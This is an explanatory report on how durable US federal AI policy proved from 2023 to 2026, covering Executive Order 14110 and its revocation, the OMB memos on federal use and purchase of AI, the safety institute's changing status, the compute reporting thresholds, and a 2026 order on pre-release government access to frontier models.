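# Did the AI governance built quickly in 2023 last? US federal AI policy after the 2025 reversal

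## The rush of AI policy in 2023 and how to judge whether it lasted

In the eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the United States went from having almost no policies aimed at the most capable AI systems to having several. President Joe Biden's White House collected safety pledges from fifteen companies. Biden signed an executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and his administration announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Congress passed none of these measures. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The institute survived but had been renamed twice by the autumn of 2026. Did haste make these measures fragile, or would they have had the same fate if the government had spent five years on them? The answer matters because new policy becomes possible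 during bursts of public alarm, and 2026 has brought another one.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

The first prominent demands came from outside government. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but no laboratory agreed to the pause. Two years later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* recalled Musk's call for a moratorium as a sign of how different the mood had been in 2023. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one.

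Between the two letters, on 16 May, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. It began, "Too often we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for regulation. He proposed licenses and tests before release, and a new agency, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who liked the idea of a federal AI agency, so the issue was not yet partisan. But there was no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules of the kind European lawmakers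 were already drafting, according to Fortune (2023).

The White House went ahead with what it could do alone. It called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and on 21 July it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. In the announcement, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House said it had consulted twenty other governments and was already preparing an executive order. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action".

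On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies across the government to work on AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Two days later, in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute, which would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The same day the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

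Advocates of regulation, and the philanthropic funders behind many of them, hurried because they thought that attention fades. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when public attention and political will make new policy possible, and nobody in 2023 could tell how long this one would stay open. Advocates and funders also thought that early rules shape later ones. The first definition of a dangerous model, or the first office with staff who know how to test one, tends to become the starting point for later policy because companies and officials have already arranged their work around it. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal warned against repeating the years when lawmakers failed to keep up with the misuse of personal data and the spread of disinformation. The worry on the other side was that a rule might be poor, or have nobody to defend it later, because few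 officials understood the technology.

### What the companies promised in July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the pledges, has eight items. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and do research on bias and privacy. They promised only to "work toward"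 sharing safety information with each other and with governments. The eighth pledge was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which the companies mostly wanted to do already.

Where a pledge in this document mentions particular models, it covers only generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The document names GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models that don't exceed that frontier. The public announcement, in AGORA's copy, says the companies will test "their AI systems" before release, without that limit. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023, which would cover nearly every serious model since then, or the date of each new release, which would cover only models more powerful than any before them.

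The companies also said they intended the pledges to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. No such federal regulation has followed, and the document does not specify whether a state or European law would count. On paper, the pledges of July 2023 have therefore outlived the executive order of October 2023, and they needed no president's decision to remain in place. Their survival has limited significance because the text provides for no inspector, timetable or penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that a company that breaks a public promise could face the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, though the commission would have to be willing to bring the case.

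### Who can undo what

One can picture the legal forms that a policy may take as a ladder, with pledges like these on the lowest rung.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Each company | It stops complying; there is no procedure |
| Executive order | Any later president, alone | A new order, which can take effect the same day |
| Agency guidance | The agency behind it, often on White House instruction | A new memo, usually without public consultation |
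| Final rule | The agency, Congress or a court | The agency proposes a repeal, takes public comments and gives reasons that a court can review; Congress can strike down a recent rule by simple majorities and the president's signature |
| Appropriation | Congress | It declines to renew the money, or takes it back by a new law |
| Statute | Congress, or a court on constitutional grounds | A new law, which needs both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto |

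An executive order can only tell agencies how to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. The reporting duty in Biden's order therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War era. Trump's revocation ended the duty but did not change the Act, so any later president could use it again.

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, shows the same limit. It requires agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) introduced it under the heading of an "Era of Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) pointed out in *What's In A Name?* that the order changes no statute and that only Congress can alter the legal definition of artificial intelligence. On the definition, the order could only demand a draft of new statutory language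 within 60 days.

Guidance is slightly more durable than an executive order. Under Biden's order, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, had issued two memos on how agencies should use and buy AI. Revoking the order did not automatically rescind them. Two days after the revocation, the law firm Wiley Rein (2025) told clients in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* that the memos' fate was uncertain and that the new administration would probably revisit at least parts of them.

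A final rule is harder to undo, because the agency has to go through the whole procedure again and explain why it changed its mind. One exception is export controls, which are exempt from most of this procedure, so an agency can withdraw a rule on selling chips abroad nearly as fast as it issued it.

An authorization is a law that permits spending on a purpose, and an appropriation is the separate yearly law that provides the money. An office can have one without the other. An appropriation is hard to place on the ladder because it is a full act of Congress but usually expires within a year. An office with no other legal basis must therefore win funding again every autumn. The top rung also protects an office less than the table suggests, because a president who cannot abolish one can still leave the director's post empty or have the staff stop doing the work.

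### Durability in four parts

Durability is therefore better judged by how well a measure keeps its legal existence, its money and staff, its function, and its independence after power changes hands. Asking only whether it survived is too blunt a test.

The institute created in 2023 shows why all four criteria are needed. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Staff have left, and it has no permanent director. One director lasted a few days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials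 told the Associated Press that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still has its legal existence and its funding, but it no longer performs the public part of its function and is losing its independence.

The evidence on independence is the weakest of the four. The former officials spoke anonymously, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by the news site The Information, which cites a White House official on a plan to move three senior people. The two accounts are consistent, and the White House did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press. A lack of publications does not prove that testing has stopped, since CNA reports that the center still has a role in examining models before release. Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the office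 more prominence and money. If they are right, the office would gain both at the expense of its independence, and a single verdict of "survived" or "died" would not capture that tradeoff.

A policy's work can also last after the policy is revoked. Biden's order no longer has legal force, but Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the order's work was complete whether or not Trump rescinded it. Agencies had written their reports, and anyone could build on them.

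### Three explanations that arrived together

The federal measures of 2023 were fast, legally weak and the work of one party, so it is impossible to tell from them alone which of the three led to the 2025 reversal. The combination was hardly a coincidence. Republicans held the House that year and Democrats the Senate, so a statute needed votes from both parties and probably years of bargaining. An administration that wanted something within months had to use what a president can do alone. The resulting measures were identified with one party, and the next president could undo them alone.

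To separate the possible reasons a policy lasts or fails, one has to look for cases where they don't occur together, such as a law that took years or an executive order that a hostile successor kept. A few known cases complicate the simple explanations. Trump's first-term executive orders on AI carried over into the Biden years, even though they had the same weak form as Biden's order and came from the other party. Givens thought that Biden's order had built on their themes. Days before leaving office, Biden signed two more orders, on AI data centers and on cybersecurity, and Wiley Rein found both still in effect after 20 January. Asked about the data center order, Trump said that it sounded like something he would like. It lasted about six months, until Trump issued his own data center order on 23 July 2025, according to the government's list, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

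Party clearly mattered to the fate of the 2023 order. Trump had campaigned on repealing it, and his platform said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale and an admirer of the new administration, what in the order was harmful, he called it too long and declined to name anything. This looks more like an objection to who issued the order than to its contents, although one executive's evasiveness is weak evidence. The data center order suggests a fourth possible explanation for whether a policy lasts, which is whether the successor wants it.

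### Federal turning points, January 2025 to November 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. Three days later he signs an order of his own on removing barriers to American AI.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs orders to speed up permits for data centers and to promote exports of American AI.
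- 24 November 2025: he launches the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories to use AI in science.
- June 2026: a new order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats it as a reversal. Compliance is voluntary.
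- 29 September 2026: six technology companies sign a one-page accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reads this as a step back toward a light touch. The order on the term "super intelligence" comes the same day, and by mid-October CAISI has become CAISSI.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with a report due in 120 days.
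- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

The Trump administration's measures on this list are orders, voluntary arrangements and a task force, so they rank as low for durability as Biden's did. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, a criticism that could also have been made of Biden's 2023 order.

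The 2026 midterm election divides the tools for making federal AI policy between the parties. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, writes that the new majority gains the power to investigate, influence spending, pass legislation, and block nominees. It cannot revoke an executive order by itself, and any bill it passes still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. The incoming House members include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, whom NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes as the architects of two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws.

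## Executive Order 14110 and what outlived its revocation

The order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 was exceptionally long. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, put the version the administration released at 111 pages. The order begins with eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Later sections turn the principles into instructions to agencies.

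*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in the order and more than 50 federal bodies with lead responsibility for at least one. About two-thirds of the requirements were in the sections on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The largest single topic was hiring AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements. Most of the order called for administrative work, such as hiring, writing guidelines, setting up task forces and commissioning studies. A much smaller part placed duties on companies.

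The order's deadlines were tight. Of its 150 requirements, 108 had deadlines, and 94 percent of those fell within a year. Stanford HAI offered two possible reasons. Agencies may have already started much of the work, or the White House may have wanted to finish as much as possible before the end of Biden's term because a new president could revoke the order, as Trump did in 2025.

On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) claimed that agencies had completed every action due that year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all", which is about the number expected from Stanford's count. By January 2025, the administration had claimed nearly everything apart from a few 2025 deadlines. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* verified 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House reported as complete after 90 days, and 49 of 69 (about seven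 in ten) after 180 days. The unverified tasks may also have been finished, since agencies often published too little for an outsider to tell. Stanford last updated the status of each requirement in June 2024, so the figure for the full year is the administration's own.

Some people in Washington thought this would be enough to protect the work. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* (2024) predicted that agencies would have carried out most of the order before any new administration could repeal it. Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it would make no sense for either candidate to throw the work away and start again.

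### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148, cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and lists the AI order as item (ggg). Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but doesn't mention AI. On 17 March, Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a letter, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), citing the laws on emergency powers. Biden had used such powers for one part of the order, on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

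Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). It directed three presidential advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that were inconsistent with, or an obstacle to, a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise its two AI memos.

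The first order withdrew Biden's instructions, but the final rules, guidance and reports that agencies had already issued stayed in place, which left agency work for this second order to cover. Unfinished work was much more vulnerable. An agency could abandon a rule it had only proposed, and duties that rested only on the president's instructions ended with them.

Early commentary differed on how much the revocation changed. *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the repeal itself had little substantive effect because agencies had essentially finished their tasks. An industry lobbyist told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that finished items would probably stay unless agencies replaced them. But *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025), by the law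 firm Hunton Andrews Kurth in the National Law Review, said that even the fate of final rules was unclear. The first two seem more accurate on the law, but Hunton's doubt had a practical basis, since a company trying to comply in January 2025 couldn't know which rules the review would target.

The Council on Foreign Relations also described the review as lasting 180 days, but in the order that is the deadline for writing an AI action plan. The review was to start immediately and had no end date, so there was never a day on which everything still in effect could be considered approved.

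### The two memos on using and buying AI

OMB issued two memos on AI on 3 April 2025, ten days after its deadline. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memo M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and "rescinds and replaces" Biden's M-24-10. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memo M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI and does the same to M-24-18. Both are therefore replacements, though some law firms and reporters called them revisions or updates. Neither Biden memo binds any agency today, but much of what they required is still in force because OMB wrote similar duties into the new memos.

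| Subject | Biden's memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | Trump's memo M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Every agency names one | Every agency keeps or names one within 60 days |
| Council of these officers | Meets to coordinate agencies | OMB convenes it within 90 days; it ends after five years unless OMB extends it |
| Public list of AI uses | Agencies flag uses that affect rights or safety | Most agencies update the list at least yearly |
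| Risk categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Safeguards for risky uses | Agencies assess, test and monitor | Agencies test before use, assess impact, monitor, keep human oversight and offer appeals |
| Failure to comply | Agencies stop using the system | Agencies stop using the system |

Analysts disagree about how much the new memo's merger of the two risk categories matters. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes a narrower focus on systems with demonstrable consequences. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much stayed the same. The memo's wording mostly supports Brookings. An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. M-24-10 used nearly the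 same test. OMB also kept a list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. An official who thinks a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing.

Biden's memo required agencies to look for and reduce discrimination in systems that affect people's rights, to notify people who suffered an adverse decision, and to offer a way to opt out where practicable. The new memo has no separate duties of that kind. Agencies must still consider civil rights when they assess a system's impact and give people some way to appeal, according to the summary in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact systems met the new standard. Small pilots are exempt, and a chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations",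 though the officer must report each waiver to OMB and the agency must publish a summary.

The officers' job has also shifted. MeriTalk quoted an April 2025 White House fact sheet that recast them as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of "layers of bureaucracy". M-25-21 makes them responsible for both promoting AI across their agency and tracking its riskiest uses, which is an awkward combination for one person. The post still exists in law and keeps part of its function, but its independence depends on how hard the agency's leadership pushes for adoption.

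The new procurement memo, M-25-22, also overlaps heavily with its predecessor, M-24-18. The Biden administration described M-24-18 as a way to manage risk, promote competition among sellers and get officials to plan together. The three themes of M-25-22 are competition, performance and risk, and cooperation between officials from different fields. Under M-25-22, contracts must permanently bar vendors from training their commercial models on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent. The memo adds a preference for American-made AI. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts when an agency renews them after that date. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) still listed M-25-22 as current policy in May 2026.

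OMB replaced the memos instead of simply withdrawing them partly because Congress had required it to have such a policy. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Biden memo, cited three sources of authority: the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and Biden's order. Trump's memo, M-25-21, cites the same two statutes but replaces Biden's order with two of Trump's. A footnote in it states that the 2020 act "required the issuance of this memorandum". That act also requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, and the 2022 act requires the lists of AI uses and some policy on contracts. The chief AI officers have no such statutory protection, as M-25-21 cites only executive orders for them.

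These duties bind only agencies. The memo on use creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an agency's AI system can't sue under the memo, only under another law.

### The other provisions

The requirement that developers report safety tests of their largest models ended with the order. Work on proposed rules also ended, according to the IAPP. The Commerce Department had two unfinished rules. One would have made the developers' reports quarterly, and the other would have required cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained very large models.

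The pilot of the National AI Research Resource survived the revocation. The National Science Foundation runs it with the Energy Department and other partners, giving academic researchers computing power and data that few universities can afford. By October 2024 it had supported more than 150 research teams in 34 states, according to the White House, on subjects from deepfake detection to medical diagnosis. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean, lasting operation to succeed the pilot, and the foundation soon invited proposals to run one. Congress had asked for a plan for such a resource before Biden's order, in a law that took effect in January 2021, but in 2026 members were still trying to pass a law establishing the resource itself.

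NIST published its generative AI profile in July 2024, on the day it was due. This voluntary guide describes the risks of AI systems that produce text, images or other content and suggests ways to manage those risks. It supplements NIST's more general AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023. The Action Plan kept the general framework but told NIST to remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. No company ever had to follow the profile, so the new administration gave up very little by leaving it in place.

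The federal hiring freeze and dismissals of early 2025 hurt the AI hiring drive more than the revocation did. The White House reported that agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists by October 2024, including over 30 in an "AI Corps" at the Department of Homeland Security. Trump froze federal hiring on the day he revoked the order. In February 2025 his administration began dismissing probationary employees, who in most federal jobs are those in their first year or two. AI specialists hired in 2024 were therefore among the easiest to dismiss, although it is unclear how many of the 250 left. The administration still valued technical recruitment after the organized effort had lapsed, and OMB's new memo "strongly encouraged" agencies to pursue it.

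DNA synthesis screening is harder to classify. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer is legitimate. The White House science office finished a screening framework in 2024, and recipients of federal research money were to buy only from companies that followed it, starting in 2025. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. The delay is odd because the administration seemed to want stronger screening, and its Action Plan, published weeks before the deadline, called for requiring it of every institution with federal research funding.

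Civil rights guidance fared worst, at least for the workplace. The Labor Department had advised federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when using AI in hiring. That advice lost its legal basis on 21 January 2025, when Trump revoked the 1965 executive order on contractors' equal-opportunity duties. Within days the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, took AI guidance off its website. In April Trump told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a practice harms one group more than another without anyone intending it. Bias in an algorithm usually takes that form. The statutes did not change, so an employer can still lose a lawsuit over a biased hiring tool, but the government is less likely to bring one.

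In health care, the protections had a firmer legal form because they were in two final rules from the Department of Health and Human Services. One, under the Affordable Care Act, requires health care providers to look for discrimination in the software that supports their decisions. The other requires developers of certified health-record software to disclose how its predictive tools work. The Biden White House counted both rules among the order's accomplishments, but the department had proposed them before Biden signed it, so the order contributed less to them than the White House suggested. Revoking the order did not repeal either one. To remove the disclosure requirement, the Trump administration had to begin a formal rulemaking, which it did in December 2025.

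The last case is the national security memorandum of October 2024, which Biden's order had called for. It directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI systems, limited how they could use them, and gave the AI Safety Institute a formal charter. Trump's list of 78 revocations doesn't include it, but the order containing that list gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend which to rescind. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump might keep most of this one because it was meant to strengthen American national security. Its current status is uncertain, and a president can replace such a document with a classified one.

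### What the survivors have in common

The table below covers eleven of the order's most consequential provisions, so they are not a random sample of its 150 requirements. It omits the institute, which has its own history, and the two health care rules, which began before the order. "Lapsed" means that work stopped without a formal repeal of the provision itself.

| Provision | Finished or running by January 2025 | Older law behind it | Fits Trump's stated aims | Outcome |
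|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' reports on large models | Running | Yes | No | Cancelled |
| Workplace civil rights guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Cancelled |
| Proposed Commerce Department rules | No | Yes | Partly | Lapsed |
| Hiring drive | Running | Only general hiring law | Yes | Lapsed |
| Memo on using AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rewritten |
| Memo on buying AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rewritten |
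| Chief AI officers and council | Running | No | Yes | Kept |
| Research resource pilot | Running | Only for a plan | Yes | Kept |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Yes | Only for the general framework | Partly | Kept |
| DNA synthesis screening | Framework only | No | Yes | Unsettled |
| National security memorandum | Issued | No | Partly | Unsettled |

In total, two were cancelled, two lapsed, two were rewritten, three were kept and two remain unsettled. Counting the chief AI officers as part of the memo that governs them would reduce the number kept to two, so the pattern matters more than the exact totals.

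Finishing a measure early helped but did not guarantee its survival. Everything that survived was complete or running when Trump took office, and the Commerce Department never finalized the rules it had only proposed. But agencies withdrew the workplace guidance within weeks, even though it was as complete as NIST's profile.

Basing a policy on an older law protects it less than it first appears. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, and the workplace guidance explained some of the country's strongest civil rights laws, yet both are gone. Those laws allowed the government to act but did not require it to keep doing so in that form. The AI in Government Act did require OMB to issue a memo, and OMB issued a new one when it discarded the old. But the act's 270-day deadline ran out in September 2021, and the first memo appeared only in March 2024, after Biden's order had demanded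 one. Stanford researchers who examined the act and two of Trump's first-term orders in December 2022 found weak and inconsistent implementation, as Stanford HAI recounts. The act therefore had little effect until Biden's order prompted OMB to comply, but it then helped OMB's guidance outlast the order.

Usefulness to the new administration is the explanation that best fits which parts of the order survived. This explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to call whatever survived useful. But in January 2025, before the outcomes were known, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Trump might keep the actions that supported American leadership in AI and remove those he saw as burdens on companies or on agencies' adoption of AI. That describes the new memos well, as well as what happened to the research pilot and the reporting duty. It doesn't explain why the hiring drive and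 DNA screening stalled, since the administration said it wanted technical talent and strict screening. The hiring drive stalled amid general cuts to the workforce, and DNA screening stalled while officials were meant to be rewriting it.

Speed looks like less of a weakness than the 2025 revocation might suggest. With looser deadlines, more of the order would have ended up like the two Commerce Department rules, which an agency could abandon without repealing anything. The workplace guidance probably wouldn't have lasted longer if the Labor Department had spent three more years on it, since the objection was to its purpose. More time might have allowed the administration to turn guidance into a final rule or a statute, though Biden didn't have the votes for a statute.

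## Government access to frontier models before release, 2023 to 2026

In January 2025, Trump cancelled a requirement that developers report on their largest models. Of everything he cancelled that month, it came closest to federal oversight of frontier AI. Less than seventeen months later, he signed an order meant to give the government access to such models before release. The Biden and Trump administrations therefore wanted much the same thing.

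### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covers large general-purpose models that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

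The 2023 duty required companies to give the government information about their models. They did not have to hand over the models or wait for permission to release them. The AI Safety Institute examined some models directly, but under separate voluntary agreements.

Because the definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet, the order set numerical thresholds for Commerce to use until it wrote its own:

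- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower, presumably because these models are much smaller and even a modest one could be dangerous. A cluster at the reporting threshold for capacity would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the general training threshold at full theoretical speed. Real clusters run well below that speed, so a month is more realistic.

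The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models were coming, whether they were reliable and secure, and what an adversary might do with them. The argument is a little strained, since a model's usefulness to a terrorist isn't obviously a matter of industrial supply. But using the act meant the administration didn't have to ask Congress for a new law.

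Commerce also began collecting information before it had a formal rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. A rule the bureau proposed that September would have required companies to email it each quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

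The proposal raised the connection speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. It left biological models to a separate survey. The bureau estimated that complying would take the companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, equivalent to between two and three full-time jobs.

The rule never became final, probably mostly because time ran out. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration, and Commerce still had to consider them and clear a final text. Trump then revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out, though his administration could still have finished the rule under the Defense Production Act. Even a final rule might have had little effect. The Trump administration declined to enforce Biden's January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes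 in a client alert, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Which models the threshold would have caught

Neither OpenAI nor xAI has published how much computation it used to train its models, so any example depends on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and roughly 4 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3.

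| Model | Estimated training operations | Compared with 10^26 | Reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | one-fifth | No |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | about 4 × 10^26 | four times | Yes |

These estimates are rough, but the answer for GPT-4 would change only if its estimate were too low by a factor of five, and the answer for Grok-3 only if its estimate were too high by a factor of four.

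GPT-4, the model behind much of the alarm of 2023, was thus well below the threshold, which the White House had meant for the next generation of models. In its September 2024 proposal, Commerce wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and that between zero and 15 companies met the criteria for models or clusters. xAI released Grok-3 about four weeks after Trump revoked the order. If the quarterly rule had been in effect by its 15 January reporting date, xAI would almost certainly have had to disclose Grok-3's training run. The reporting duty ended just as models began to cross the threshold, so it is hard to judge how useful the reports would have been.

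### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defenses before it became more widely available, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI also announced a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says the two announcements reshaped the administration's approach to AI. It describes months of reported debate between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials worried about regulation, with several abrupt reversals.

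The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a late-May signing of an AI executive order, then postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). A personal newsletter, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), dates the postponement to 21 May and quotes Trump as unwilling to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

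Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult. Trump seems to have objected more to the length of the delay than to government access itself.

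Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up the new system: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The process has four steps:

1. The three bodies develop a classified set of tests, or benchmarks, for the cyber abilities of AI models, and a threshold.
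2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

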